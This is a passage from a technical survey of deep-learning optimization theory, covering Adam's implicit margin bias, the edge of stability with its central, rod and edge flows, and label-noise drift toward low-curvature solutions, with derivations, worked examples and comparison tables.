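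If Adam moved every parameter at the full learning rate, the parameters would grow like $t^{\alpha+1}$ and the scores like $t^{L(\alpha+1)}$. In the slow regime, where $L(\alpha+1)<1$, the growth in the scores per step tends to zero. The gradient then changes little over the averaging period, so the ratio of the averages is close to $\pm1$ for every parameter with a substantial share of the gradient.

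Above the lower boundary, the gradient would have to shrink faster and faster, and the denominator could not keep up. Adam's steps become much smaller than the learning rate, which slows the growth of the scores until the loss and the denominator shrink at nearly the same pace. Gronich and Vardi proved that

$$-\log\mathcal L(t)=\frac{c_2}{2}\,t+\text{smaller terms},\qquad c_2=-\log\beta_2 .$$

The leading term does not depend on the learning rate or its schedule. With $\beta_2=0.999$, the loss falls tenfold about every 4,600 steps.

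The upper boundary determines whether the denominator keeps a memory of early training. Let $\zeta=\alpha-(\frac1L-1)$ be the distance above the lower boundary. The scores now grow in proportion to $t$, so the parameters grow like $t^{1/L}$, and the ratio of Adam's averages has to shrink roughly like $t^{-\zeta}$. To compare early and late gradients fairly, multiply $v_t$ by $e^{c_2t}$, which removes the decay common to all coordinates. Each new squared gradient increases this rescaled average by a fraction of about $t^{-2\zeta}$. If $2\zeta\le1$, these fractions have an infinite sum, and late gradients eventually swamp the early ones. If $2\zeta>1$, the sum is finite and

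$$e^{c_2t}\,v_t[j]\;\longrightarrow\;\omega_j<\infty$$

for every parameter $j$. For three layers and a constant learning rate, $\zeta=2/3$, and the bound on the remaining distance to $\omega_j$ shrinks like $t^{-1/3}$.

From then on, Adam divides each gradient by $\sqrt{\omega_j}$ and by a factor common to all parameters, which makes it gradient descent with momentum and a fixed multiplier for each parameter. Early gradients, which depend on the initialization, permanently affect $\omega_j$. Gunasekar and colleagues had found a similar effect in AdaGrad, an older optimizer that divides by the square root of the sum of all past squared gradients. On separable data with the exponential loss, this sum stays finite, so AdaGrad's limit direction can depend on the starting point and the learning rate.

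### What the fast regime rules out

The weighted margin that remains comes from the problem

$$\min_\theta\ \tfrac12\sum_j\sqrt{\omega_j}\,\theta_j^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad q_n(\theta)\ge1\ \text{ for all } n,$$

where $q_n$ is the score of example $n$. Every limit point of the normalized parameters lies in the direction of a KKT point of this problem. The weights $\omega_j$ come from the run itself, so the theorem does not say in advance which classifier a given run will approach.

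Another possible description would use the same function for all runs. Gronich and Vardi define an implicit margin regularizer as a function $R(\theta)$ that is chosen before seeing the data and meets a condition on every dataset. Whenever Adam reaches zero loss and converges in direction to a classifier with a positive margin, the limit must be a KKT point of minimizing $R(\theta)$ subject to $q_n(\theta)\ge1$. They prove two restrictions on such functions in the fast regime with the exponential loss.

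For deep linear networks with two inputs and one neuron per hidden layer, $R$ must be constant. For deep linear networks of any width, a convex $R$ must be constant. Squared norms are convex, so Adam has no fixed norm whose margin it maximizes on these networks. A nonconvex $R$ remains possible for wider networks, but it would have to be constant on the parameters that make the network equivalent to one with a single neuron per layer. These results do not cover ReLU networks.

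The proof uses the network $f(x)=b_1\cdots b_{L-1}\langle u,x\rangle$ and two positive training examples, such as $(2,1)$ and $(M,0)$ with a large $M$. Late in training, $(2,1)$ has the smaller score and dominates the gradient. But $(M,0)$ can produce large gradients early on, and these affect only the first entry of $u$ and the factors $b_j$. The initialization determines how large these early gradients are, and therefore how heavily $\omega$ penalizes the first entry of $u$ compared with the second.

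With the same data, architecture, optimizer and schedule, and for large enough $M$, one initialization leads to $u$ pointing along $(3,4)$ and another to $u$ pointing along $(1,4)$, with all $b_j$ positive in both cases. The first classifier then gives the new input $(1,-0.5)$ a positive score, and the second gives it a negative score.

The proof that $R$ must be constant starts with the surface of parameters for which $(2,1)$ has a score of exactly 1. Adam can reach every direction in a region of this surface if it starts from the right place. At each of these points, only the constraint for $(2,1)$ is active, so the KKT conditions require the gradient of $R$ to be perpendicular to the surface, and $R$ cannot change along it. Varying the first training example gives other surfaces that meet at common boundary points. Together with the symmetries of the network, these surfaces cover the whole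 parameter space.

### Tests on three-layer networks

Gronich and Vardi trained three-layer ReLU networks on 1,024 MNIST digits, again classified as even or odd, with $\alpha$ between −0.7 and 0. In runs with $\epsilon=0$ and very small initial weights, they trained until the loss reached $10^{-20}$. The loss fell at close to the predicted rate for every $\alpha$ of −0.5 or higher, and much more slowly for $\alpha=-0.7$. The maximum-coordinate margin was largest in the slow regime and smallest in the fast one.

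They also took the weights $\omega$ from the end of one run at a constant learning rate and used them to measure the margins of that run and four others. The original run had the largest margin under its own weights. In the slow regime it did not, which fits the theory. These results support the proposed mechanism, but they explain the outcome only after the fact, because the weights were unknown until training ended.

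With the usual $\epsilon=10^{-8}$ and ordinary initial weights, the margins were similar to those with $\epsilon=0$ for most of training. Near the end, the stability constant $\epsilon$ caused the maximum-coordinate margin to fall and the Euclidean margin to rise for $\alpha\le-0.5$, although the ordering of the three regimes was still visible when training stopped. A real run can thus meet the conditions of different theorems at different times and stop before it reaches the limit described by any of them.

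### Assumptions and conclusions

The theorems that omit the stability constant cover either deep networks or training on one example at a time, but not both. Below, a "decaying" learning rate is one that goes to zero while its sum or integral diverges.

| Result | Optimizer and model | Main conditions | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gunasekar and colleagues | Steepest descent, linear | Small enough steps | Largest margin in the optimizer's own norm |
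| Tsilivis and colleagues | Steepest descent, homogeneous networks | Continuous time, loss low enough at some point | KKT point for that norm |
| Fan and colleagues | Spectral descent and Muon, linear with several classes | Decaying learning rate | Largest spectral margin |
| Wang and colleagues | Adam without momentum, homogeneous networks | $\epsilon$ dominates the denominator | Euclidean margin bias |
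| Zhang and colleagues | Adam, linear | $\epsilon=0$, full batch, decaying learning rate | Largest maximum-coordinate margin |
| Xie and Li | AdamW, smooth models and losses | $\epsilon=0$, parameters converge | KKT point of the loss under a maximum-coordinate bound |
| Baek and colleagues | Adam, linear | $\epsilon=0$, one example at a time, equal feature sizes within each example | Largest Euclidean margin |
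| Baek and colleagues | Signum, linear | Any batch size, momentum close to 1, decaying learning rate | Nearly the largest maximum-coordinate margin |
| Gronich and Vardi | Muon, smooth homogeneous networks | Learning rate falls faster than $t^{1/L-1}$, direction converges | KKT point for the largest spectral norm of any layer |
| Gronich and Vardi | Adam, smooth homogeneous networks | As for Muon, with $\epsilon=0$ and full batch | KKT point for the maximum-coordinate norm |
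| Gronich and Vardi, intermediate regime | Adam, homogeneous networks | $\epsilon=0$, full batch, gradient direction converges with no zero entries | KKT point for the maximum-coordinate norm |
| Gronich and Vardi, fast regime | Adam, homogeneous networks | $\epsilon=0$, full batch, zero loss with a positive margin | KKT point for a weighted Euclidean norm that depends on the run |

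## Learning rate and the edge of stability

Many of the theorems about margins assume a small or shrinking learning rate, but practitioners often use larger, constant rates. The curvature of the loss limits how large the rate can be before training becomes unstable, and this limit affects which solutions training can reach.

### The stability threshold

Suppose the loss has a single parameter $x$ and constant curvature $\lambda$, so that $L(x)=\tfrac12\lambda x^2$. The gradient is $\lambda x$, and one step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ gives

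$$x_{t+1}=(1-\eta\lambda)\,x_t .$$

If $\lambda$ is below $2/\eta$, the factor $1-\eta\lambda$ lies between $-1$ and 1, and $x$ shrinks toward the minimum. If $\lambda$ is above $2/\eta$, the factor is below $-1$, so $x$ changes sign at every step and grows. Gradient descent therefore converges for curvatures below 200 at a learning rate of 0.01, but only for those below 100 at a rate of 0.02. At a rate of 0.01, a curvature of 190 multiplies $x$ by $-0.9$ per step, and a curvature of 210 multiplies it by $-1.1$, which makes it about ten times as large after 24 steps.

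With several parameters, the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, replaces $\lambda$. Its eigenvectors are perpendicular directions, and each eigenvalue is the curvature along one of them. On a quadratic loss, the formula applies separately along each eigenvector, so the oscillation grows when the largest eigenvalue, called the sharpness, exceeds $2/\eta$. In the regression with one training example, the Hessian has eigenvalues 5 and 0, which is why the run diverged for learning rates above $2/5=0.4$.

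Gradient descent cannot settle at an exact fit whose sharpness is above the threshold $2/\eta$, because almost any small displacement along the sharpest direction would grow.

### Progressive sharpening

Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) found that when a neural network is trained with full-batch gradient descent, the sharpness of its loss tends to rise until it reaches $2/\eta$, then hovers around that value. The rise is known as progressive sharpening, and they called the regime that follows the edge of stability. In this regime, the training loss goes up and down over short periods but keeps falling over longer ones.

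Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024) give a typical example in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*. They trained a Vision Transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, on part of CIFAR-10 with squared error and a learning rate of 0.01. The sharpness reached 200 at around step 2,900. The second-largest eigenvalue reached 200 at around step 3,600, and from then on the weights oscillated in two directions at once. In *The Origin of Edge of Stability*, Litman (2026) trained a three-layer network at a learning rate of 0.5, and the sharpness leveled off near 4.

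Sharpness does not rise in every run. Lee and Lee (2026), in *A Journey to the Edge of Stability*, trained a two-layer network on CIFAR-10 in batches of 4,096 images, using ten variants of SGD, most with some form of momentum, at many learning rates. At the lowest rates, sharpness ended below its initial value. At intermediate rates it fell and then rose, and at the highest rates it settled at the threshold. After they adjusted the learning rates for momentum, the curves for all ten optimizers nearly coincided until each came close to its own threshold. Every run lasted 200,000 steps, so those at the lowest rates covered only a short part of the path, and their sharpness might have risen with longer training.

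Litman has an argument for why the curvature ends up near $2/\eta$ in particular. Let $d_k$ be the $k$-th step and $r_k$ a weighted average of the curvature along it, measured in the direction of the step. The exact change in the loss is

$$L(w_{k+1})-L(w_k)=-\tfrac12\|d_k\|^2\left(\tfrac2\eta-r_k\right).$$

A step lowers the loss exactly when $r_k$ is below $2/\eta$. The total fall in the loss over a run is finite, since the loss cannot go below its minimum. If the loss stays bounded and the squared step lengths have an infinite sum, then the average of $r_k$, weighted by squared step length, must approach $2/\eta$. For example, if $\eta=0.01$, the loss falls by 2 in total and the squared step lengths sum to 1, then the average is 196, compared with $2/\eta=200$.

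A run that converges after a few short steps also satisfies this identity, though its curvature never comes near the threshold. The argument therefore explains which value the curvature approaches if the weights keep moving, but not whether a given network will reach it. Cohen and Damian treat the origin of progressive sharpening as unexplained.

### Self-stabilization

On a quadratic loss, the oscillation would grow until the run diverged. Damian, Nichani and Lee (2023) showed that the third-order term in the expansion of a network's loss can prevent this. Let $\bar w$ be the center of the oscillation, $u$ the sharpest direction, $x$ the displacement along it and $S$ the sharpness. The gradient at the displaced point is approximately

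$$\nabla L(\bar w+xu)\approx\nabla L(\bar w)+x\,S(\bar w)\,u+\tfrac12x^2\,\nabla S(\bar w).$$

The middle term changes sign with $x$, which produces the oscillation. The last term points the same way whether $x$ is positive or negative, because $x^2$ is never negative. It is a multiple of the gradient of the sharpness, so stepping against it lowers the sharpness, and it grows with the oscillation.

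The artificial loss $L(x,s)=\tfrac12sx^2-10s$ is simple enough to follow the whole cycle. Here $s$ is the curvature in the $x$ direction, and the term $-10s$ makes it rise, as in progressive sharpening. With a learning rate of 0.01, gradient descent replaces $x$ by $(1-0.01s)x$ and adds $0.01(10-\tfrac12x^2)$ to $s$ at each step. A run that starts at the threshold with a tiny displacement goes as follows:

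| Step | Curvature $s$ | Size of $x$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200.0 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 210.0 | 1.2 |
| 114 | 210.9 | 4.9 |
| 125 | 207.7 | 14.1 |
| 132 | 198.4 | 18.8 |
| 140 | 188.7 | 10.8 |
| 147 | 187.3 | 4.3 |

The curvature first climbs by about 0.1 per step. Once the oscillation is large, the curvature falls by as much as 1.7 per step, to well below the threshold. The oscillation then dies down, and the curvature starts to climb slowly again. The sharpness of real networks shows the same sawtooth pattern.

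Damian and colleagues proved that gradient descent stays close to the simpler path of projected gradient descent while only one eigenvalue is at the threshold, provided the loss meets further conditions. Projected gradient descent returns to the region where sharpness is at most $2/\eta$ after every step. According to Cohen and colleagues, it is more common for several eigenvalues to be at the threshold, and the individual oscillations are then often chaotic.

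*Product-Stability* (Gan, 2026) works out the endpoint exactly for a model with one weight in each of two layers. The output is the product $xy$, and the loss $l(xy)$ is lowest at $xy=z_*$. Every pair of weights with this product is a minimum with sharpness $l''(z_*)(x^2+y^2)$, so minima are sharper when the two weights differ more in size. Gan considered a class of losses that includes cross-entropy, and runs that start near a minimum with sharpness somewhat above $2/\eta$. If the learning rate $\eta$ is small enough, these runs oscillate, drift toward flatter minima and converge to one with sharpness just below $2/\eta$. For cross-entropy with a target probability of one half, the formula gives a final sharpness of about $2/\eta-0.375\eta$. All these minima give the same output, so in this model the learning rate affects the final weights but not the function.

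In logistic regression on separable data, by contrast, the edge of stability is only temporary. The curvature tends to zero as the weights grow, so any constant learning rate eventually becomes stable.

### Averaging over the oscillation

In the artificial example, the curvature has no long-term trend if the cycles keep returning it to the threshold. The average of $10-\tfrac12x^2$ must then be zero, so the average of $x^2$ is 20, whatever the shape of the cycles. Cohen and colleagues apply this reasoning to general losses in their central flow, a differential equation for the center of the oscillation.

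The first step is to average the expanded gradient over the oscillation. The displacement $x$ averages to zero, so the middle term disappears. The average of $x^2$, written $\sigma^2$, does not, which leaves

$$\frac{dw}{dt}=-\eta\left[\nabla L(w)+\tfrac12\sigma^2\,\nabla S(w)\right].$$

The average path thus follows the gradient of the loss plus a penalty on sharpness. To find the strength of the penalty, we compute how fast the sharpness changes along this path:

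$$\frac{dS}{dt}=\eta\,\langle\nabla S,-\nabla L\rangle-\tfrac12\eta\,\sigma^2\,\|\nabla S\|^2 .$$

The first term is progressive sharpening, and the second is the push from the oscillation. In experiments the sharpness stays near $2/\eta$, so Cohen and colleagues set its rate of change to zero and solve for the size of the oscillation:

$$\sigma^2=\frac{2\,\langle\nabla S,-\nabla L\rangle}{\|\nabla S\|^2}.$$

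In the artificial example, this gives 20, as before. The formula applies while the sharpness is at the threshold and would otherwise rise. If the sharpness is lower, or would fall by itself, $\sigma^2$ is zero and the central flow is ordinary gradient flow.

Substituting the value of $\sigma^2$ removes the loss gradient's component along $\nabla S$, so the central flow moves along the boundary of the region where the sharpness is at most $2/\eta$. When several eigenvalues are at the threshold, a covariance matrix replaces $\sigma^2$. Three conditions determine this matrix: no eigenvalue may rise above the threshold, the oscillation must stay within the directions whose eigenvalues are at the threshold, and the average squared displacement in each direction cannot be negative.

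The learning rate sets both the speed of training along this path and the sharpness boundary. Suppose two runs start from the same weights, with learning rates of 0.01 and 0.02. Both roughly follow the gradient-flow path until the sharpness reaches 100. The run with the larger rate then has to leave that path and follow its boundary, while the other can continue to a sharpness of 200. After that split, the two runs can approach different exact fits.

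The averaging also explains the uneven loss. Along the central flow the loss never rises, though it falls no faster than it would under gradient flow from the same point. At each step the actual weights are to one side of the center, which adds $\sigma^2/\eta$ to the average loss when one direction oscillates, or 2,000 in the artificial example, where $\sigma^2=20$ and $\eta=0.01$. The measured loss can therefore rise while the loss at the center falls.

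### How well the central flow matches training

The derivation of the central flow is informal, so the evidence for it comes from experiments. Cohen and colleagues ran the optimizer and its central flow from the same initial weights and compared their paths for six kinds of small network. A convolutional network, a residual network and a Vision Transformer classified images from part of CIFAR-10. Three sequence models, an LSTM, a Transformer and a Mamba network, learned to sort artificial data. The tests included both squared error and cross-entropy losses.

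The weights of gradient descent generally stayed close to those of the central flow but moved far from those of gradient flow. The central flow also matched the smoothed loss curves, the size of the oscillations and, usually, the network's outputs, whereas gradient flow led to a different function. Barrett and Dherin (2021) had proposed correcting gradient flow with a penalty on the squared gradient norm. Cohen and colleagues found that this correction helped a little when training was below the threshold but failed at the edge of stability.

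The central flow becomes less accurate as the learning rate increases. In a convolutional network trained at several rates, the flow still matched gradient descent's training loss at the larger rates, but the two gave visibly different outputs on a test example. Large spikes and higher-order terms in the loss can also cause errors, more often with cross-entropy than with squared error. The approximation often fails for networks with max pooling or ReLU units because their slopes change abruptly, which is a substantial restriction since many standard networks use ReLU.

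Computing the central flow requires the training data, architecture, initial weights and learning rate, but no measurements from the actual run, so it can predict a run in advance. But the calculation must follow training from start to finish, repeatedly finding the sharpest directions and the third derivatives of the loss. This takes far more computation than training the network, and Cohen and colleagues could do it only for small networks and datasets.

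### The threshold for Adam

Adaptive optimizers divide each parameter's step by a separate denominator, so ordinary sharpness does not determine whether they are stable. For RMSProp, which is Adam without momentum, let $D$ be the diagonal matrix of the denominators $\sqrt{v}$, and let $H$ be the Hessian. If $D$ changes slowly, stability depends on the preconditioned sharpness, which is the largest eigenvalue of $D^{-1}H$. The threshold for RMSProp is again $2/\eta$.

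Adam's momentum raises the threshold. Consider a direction with preconditioned curvature $\lambda$ after the first steps, when Adam's correction to its averages has become negligible. Eliminating the averaged gradient from the update gives

$$x_{t+1}=\bigl(1+\beta_1-\eta(1-\beta_1)\lambda\bigr)x_t-\beta_1x_{t-1}.$$

At the threshold, $x$ switches between two values of equal size and opposite sign. Inserting $1$ and $-1$ in turn gives

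$$\lambda=\frac{2(1+\beta_1)}{(1-\beta_1)\,\eta}.$$

For the default $\beta_1=0.9$, this threshold is $38/\eta$, or 38,000 at a learning rate of 0.001. Heavy-ball momentum without Adam's denominators has a threshold of $2(1+\beta)/\eta$ for the ordinary sharpness, or $3.8/\eta$ with $\beta=0.9$. The thresholds differ because Adam multiplies each new gradient by $1-\beta_1$ and heavy-ball momentum does not. Lee and Lee found that the type of momentum determined where the sharpness settled in their large-batch runs.

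Cohen, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) observed that adaptive optimizers also train at an edge of stability, where the preconditioned sharpness stays near its threshold but the ordinary sharpness has no such limit. Oscillations increase the squared gradients, which increases the denominators and shrinks the steps. An adaptive optimizer can therefore regain stability by taking smaller steps or by moving to a flatter region.

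To isolate these two effects, Cohen and colleagues studied a version of RMSProp with one denominator $\sqrt\nu$ for all parameters. At the edge of stability, its actual step size, $\eta/\sqrt\nu$, equals $2/S(w)$ on average, which is the largest stable step for plain gradient descent at the same weights. This value does not depend on $\eta$, so in this regime the learning rate affects the average path only through the strength of the sharpness penalty. If the denominator has no memory of earlier gradients, $\sigma^2$ is about $\eta^2/4$, so doubling the learning rate makes the penalty four times as strong. When Cohen and colleagues removed the penalty from the equation, training moved into sharper regions, where it had to take smaller steps, and eventually became slower.

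Ordinary RMSProp, with its separate denominators, also measures flatness differently from gradient descent, so the two can favor different solutions even if both favor flat ones. For large learning rates and little memory in the denominators, Cohen and colleagues derived a penalty on the trace of $\hat P$, the diagonal matrix with the smallest trace for which $2\hat P-H$ has no negative eigenvalue. If the Hessian $H$ is diagonal with positive entries, the trace of $\hat P$ is half the sum of the curvatures. A point with curvatures 100 and 100 then has lower sharpness than a point with curvatures 180 and 1, but a higher trace of $\hat P$, 100 against 90.5.

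Cohen and colleagues tested central flows for gradient descent and both versions of RMSProp, and found a slightly worse match for RMSProp. *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling* (Regis and Chewi, 2026) derives central flows for heavy-ball momentum and Adam. In a fully connected network trained with AdamW at a learning rate of 0.00001, the paper's model followed the run more closely than an equation that ignores the oscillation.

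### Random batches

With SGD, the ordinary sharpness settles below $2/\eta$, and it settles lower with smaller batches. Andreyev and Beneventano (2024) identified another quantity, batch sharpness, that settles at $2/\eta$. Batch sharpness is the curvature of a random batch's loss in the direction of that batch's gradient, averaged over batches.

Liao, Kolomvaki and Kyrillidis (2026), in *SGD at the Edge of Stability*, extended the self-stabilization argument to explain the lower sharpness. Let $y$ be the sharpness minus $2/\eta$, and let $\zeta_t$ be the gradient noise along the sharpest direction. The displacement then follows

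$$x_{t+1}=-(1+\eta y)\,x_t-\eta\,\zeta_t .$$

The sharpness stays level only if the average of $x^2$ is $2\alpha/\beta$. Here $\alpha=-\langle\nabla L,\nabla S\rangle$ is the strength of progressive sharpening, and $\beta$ is the squared length of $\nabla S$ without its component along the sharpest direction. Noise keeps adding to the oscillation, so the oscillation can stay at this size only if the factor $1+\eta y$ is below 1. That requires a sharpness below $2/\eta$. If the noise has variance $\sigma_u^2$, the balance is approximately

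$$S\approx\frac2\eta-\frac{\eta\,\beta\,\sigma_u^2}{4\alpha}.$$

In the artificial example, $\alpha=10$ and $\beta=1$. With $\eta=0.01$ and noise with a standard deviation of 200, the sharpness would settle near 190. Halving the batch size roughly doubles the variance, which would lower it to about 180. (Gradient noise can also reduce curvature through a slow drift among zero-loss solutions.)

Liao and colleagues report that the formula agreed with measurements in fully connected, convolutional and residual networks on CIFAR-10. Their theory assumes that only one eigenvalue is near the threshold. It also uses the values of $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\sigma_u^2$ at weights that training has reached. One can predict before training that smaller batches will lower the sharpness, but calculating by how much requires training the network or simulating its training.

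### Rod flow and edge flow

The central flow averages over whole cycles, so it leaves out the first overshoot of the sharpness and the loss spikes that come with it. Regis and Chewi distinguish three time scales. The weights switch sides at every step, the oscillation grows and dies down over many steps, and the center drifts even more slowly. The central flow averages over the first two time scales, while rod flow averages over only the first.

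Rod flow treats two successive positions of the weights as the ends of a rod. The midpoint moves with the average gradient at the two ends. A matrix $\Sigma$ records the rod's length and direction and follows

$$\frac{d\Sigma}{dt}=\frac{\eta^2}{2}\,\overline{gg^\top}-2\Sigma ,$$

where $\overline{gg^\top}$ averages the outer products of the gradients at the two ends. In a direction with curvature $\lambda$, where the oscillation dominates the gradient, the first term is about $\tfrac12(\eta\lambda)^2\Sigma$. It exceeds $2\Sigma$ when $\lambda$ is above $2/\eta$, so the rod grows exactly when the oscillation should.

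Marion (2026) argued in *Edge Flow* that this version fails to reproduce self-stabilization when training first reaches the threshold. Regis and Chewi also found an error in the original formulation and reported that their corrected rod flow follows training runs through this transition.

Marion's edge flow has separate equations for the center $\bar w$, the direction of the oscillation $u$ and its size $x$. The center moves with the average gradient at the two ends, as in rod flow. The direction turns toward the top eigenvector of the Hessian, and the size obeys

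$$\frac{dx}{dt}=\left(S(\bar w)-\frac2\eta\right)x ,$$

with time measured so that one step of gradient descent takes $\eta$ units. Unlike in the central flow, nothing forces the sharpness to stay at the threshold. It stays there because a larger oscillation pushes the center toward flatter regions. On a Vision Transformer trained at a rate of 0.02, edge flow reproduced both the loss spikes and the swings in sharpness, with small errors that Marion attributes to the finite steps of the simulation.

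Edge flow needs a starting size for the oscillation, which represents small disturbances such as rounding errors. This size affects the first spike. If the artificial run starts at $x=0.0001$ instead of 0.01, the oscillation takes longer to build up, and the curvature peaks at about 215 instead of 211. Marion therefore suggests keeping the oscillation above a higher minimum size to reduce spikes.

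| Model | What it calculates | Inputs besides the training loss, initial weights and learning rate | Work at each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central flow | Average path and size of the oscillation | Any memory settings of the optimizer | Top eigenvectors, third derivatives and a small optimization problem |
| Rod flow | Midpoint and extent of successive positions | Starting size of the oscillation | Gradients at both ends and updates to a matrix |
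| Edge flow | Center, direction and size of the oscillation | Starting size and direction of the oscillation | Two gradients and one product of the Hessian with a vector |
| Liao and colleagues' formula | Level at which the sharpness settles under SGD | $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\sigma_u^2$ near the threshold | A single calculation |

The three flows can predict a full-batch run in advance, but only by simulating it. Edge flow needs the least compute, and its coarsest form needs about three times as much as gradient descent. Without a simulation, the learning rate gives only the threshold. At a rate of 0.01, one can predict that the sharpness of a full-batch run will not stay far above 200, but not when it will reach 200 or how the network will label a new image.

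## Drift along the set of zero-loss solutions

Full-batch gradient descent stops once it reaches an exact fit, but noisy updates can keep moving the parameters. If the noise persists at exact fits, it repeatedly pushes the parameters off the zero-loss set and the gradient pulls them back, which shifts them slightly along the set. Over a long run these shifts add up, and the network can end at a very different exact fit even though its training error has stayed close to zero.

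### Noise that persists at an exact fit

Let $f_i(\theta)$ be the model's output on training example $i$, with target $y_i$ and squared loss $\tfrac12(f_i(\theta)-y_i)^2$. The gradient for that example is $(f_i-y_i)\nabla f_i$. At an exact fit, $f_i=y_i$ for every example, so the update is zero for any batch. Ordinary SGD therefore stays at any exact fit where it starts, even one that generalizes badly, as Damian, Ma and Lee (2021) point out in *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers*. Marusic, Wenger and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing the Edge of Stability in Variational Training Without Priors*, contrast this with training on randomly sampled weights, where the noise persists at an exact fit as long as the weights keep varying.

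Most of the theory uses label noise. Each time training uses an example, it adds a fresh random error $\varepsilon$, equal to $\sigma$ or $-\sigma$, to the target:

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta\,\bigl(f_i(\theta_t)-y_i-\varepsilon\bigr)\,\nabla f_i(\theta_t).$$

At an exact fit this step is $\eta\,\varepsilon\,\nabla f_i$, which averages to zero but is not itself zero. Blanc, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process*, note that the procedure is the same as ordinary SGD on a dataset that contains every input twice, with targets $y_i+\sigma$ and $y_i-\sigma$. No model can fit both copies, so the batch noise never vanishes. They suggest, but do not prove, that ordinary SGD might behave similarly on real data that are hard to fit.

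### Where the drift comes from

At an exact fit, the Hessian of the average loss over $n$ examples is

$$H=\frac1n\sum_i\nabla f_i\nabla f_i^\top,\qquad \mathrm{tr}\,H=\frac1n\sum_i\|\nabla f_i\|^2 .$$

The trace is the sum of the eigenvalues, so it measures total curvature, whereas sharpness measures only the largest. The label noise in the gradient has covariance $\sigma^2H$, so it acts only in directions where the loss is curved and has no component along the zero-loss set.

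In a direction with curvature $h$, each step multiplies the displacement by $1-\eta h$ and adds noise with variance $\eta^2\sigma^2h$. The variance $s$ of the displacement settles where these effects balance:

$$s=(1-\eta h)^2s+\eta^2\sigma^2h\quad\Longrightarrow\quad s=\frac{\eta\sigma^2}{2-\eta h}\approx\frac{\eta\sigma^2}{2}.$$

For small learning rates this is the same in every curved direction, because higher curvature brings both more noise and a stronger pull back.

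As with the oscillations at the edge of stability, the third-order term of the loss turns these fluctuations into a steady push toward lower curvature. Every curved direction contributes equally, so the push is against the gradient of $\mathrm{tr}\,H$, with strength $\eta\sigma^2/4$. Perpendicular to the zero-loss set, the loss gradient holds the parameters in place. Along the set nothing opposes the push, and the average movement per step is

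$$-\frac{\eta^2\sigma^2}{4}\,\nabla_{\Gamma}\,\mathrm{tr}\,H ,$$

where $\nabla_\Gamma$ is the part of the gradient that points along the set. The fluctuations settle within about $1/\eta$ steps, but it takes about $1/\eta^2$ steps to drift a fixed distance.

Ordinary linear regression has no such drift because $\nabla f_i$ is the input $x_i$, so the trace is the same at every exact fit. Blanc and colleagues likewise found no effect in ReLU networks with only one layer of trainable weights.

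### Two weights multiplied together

The model $a\cdot b$ with a single target of 1 fits exactly along the curve $ab=1$, where the trace is $a^2+b^2$. For positive weights, the trace is smallest at $a=b=1$.

Let $r=ab-1-\varepsilon$ be the error including the label noise. One step replaces $a$ by $a-\eta rb$ and $b$ by $b-\eta ra$, and multiplying out gives

$$a_{t+1}^2-b_{t+1}^2=(1-\eta^2r^2)\,(a_t^2-b_t^2).$$

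The difference between the squares, or imbalance, shrinks at every step with a nonzero error, whatever the error's sign. Near an exact fit, $r^2$ is about $\sigma^2$, so the imbalance decays at a rate of about $\eta^2\sigma^2$ per step. With $\eta=0.01$ and $\sigma=0.5$, a run that starts at $(2,0.5)$ takes about 27,000 steps to halve the imbalance, which brings it to roughly $(1.52,0.66)$. At half the learning rate, the same halving takes about 110,000 steps. The drift ends close to $(1,1)$.

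The trace falls from 4.25 to about 2 along the way, but every point on the curve computes the same function.

### The regression example with squared weights

The same pressure can change predictions completely. Take the regression with $w_1+2w_2=5$ and write each weight as $w_i=u_i^2-v_i^2$. The trace on the zero-loss set is

$$4(u_1^2+v_1^2)+16(u_2^2+v_2^2).$$

For given weights, the trace is smallest when one member of each pair $u_i,v_i$ is zero, where it equals $4(|w_1|+4|w_2|)$. This is 40 at $(0,5/2)$, 36 at $(1,2)$ and 20 at $(5,0)$, which is the minimum. Half as much weight on the second feature produces the same output, but each unit of that weight adds four times as much to the trace.

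The update rule leads to the same point. Let $r$ again be the error, including label noise. One step multiplies $u_1$ by $1-2\eta r$ and $v_1$ by $1+2\eta r$, so it multiplies their product by $1-4\eta^2r^2$. It multiplies the product of the second pair by $1-16\eta^2r^2$. Gradient flow keeps both products at their starting value $\alpha$, and its endpoint depends on $\alpha$. Label noise shrinks both products toward zero, the second about four times as fast as the first.

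The table shows the average path for a learning rate of 0.001 and label noise of size 1. The path starts from the exact fit that gradient flow reaches with $\alpha=1$.

| Further steps | Average weights $(w_1,w_2)$ | Trace | Prediction at $(2,-1)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.92, 2.04) | 54.5 | −0.2 |
| 125,000 | (1.89, 1.56) | 34.2 | 2.2 |
| 250,000 | (2.80, 1.10) | 29.2 | 4.5 |
| 500,000 | (4.32, 0.34) | 22.8 | 8.3 |
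| 1,000,000 | (4.98, 0.01) | 20.1 | 10.0 |

The average prediction on the training input stays at about 5, while the prediction at $(2,-1)$ rises from about 0 to 10. Gradient flow from vanishingly small initial weights goes to the other end of the line, $(0,5/2)$, and predicts $-2.5$. Both endpoints have a single nonzero weight, so knowing that training favors sparse solutions isn't enough to predict which one it reaches.

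With label noise, the endpoint is the same for any start in which no parameter is exactly zero. One can therefore forecast 10 without knowing the initial weights, provided the run is long enough. For a run that stopped after 250,000 steps, that forecast would be off by 5.5.

In *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?*, Li, Wang and Arora (2021) proved a general version for this kind of model. They assume that only $\kappa$ of $d$ true weights are nonzero and that the inputs are random. SGD with label noise and a small enough constant learning rate then recovers the true weights from almost any initialization, using a number of examples proportional to $\kappa\ln d$. Gradient descent started with very large weights, in the kernel regime, needs a number proportional to $d$. With 500 examples and 10,000 weights, gradient descent's expected squared error in that regime is at least 95% of the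 squared length of the true weight vector.

### How far the theorems reach

Blanc and colleagues proved that the parameters move away from an exact fit if moving along the zero-loss set can still reduce the trace. Their theorem covers $\eta^{-1.6}$ steps, during which the parameters move a distance proportional to $\eta^{0.4}$. For a learning rate of 0.001, that is about 63,000 steps and a distance of about 0.06 times a constant. The distance shrinks to zero as the learning rate does, so the theorem describes only the beginning of the drift.

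Damian and colleagues joined many such short stretches together. They showed that SGD with label noise comes close to a stationary point of $L+\lambda R$, with

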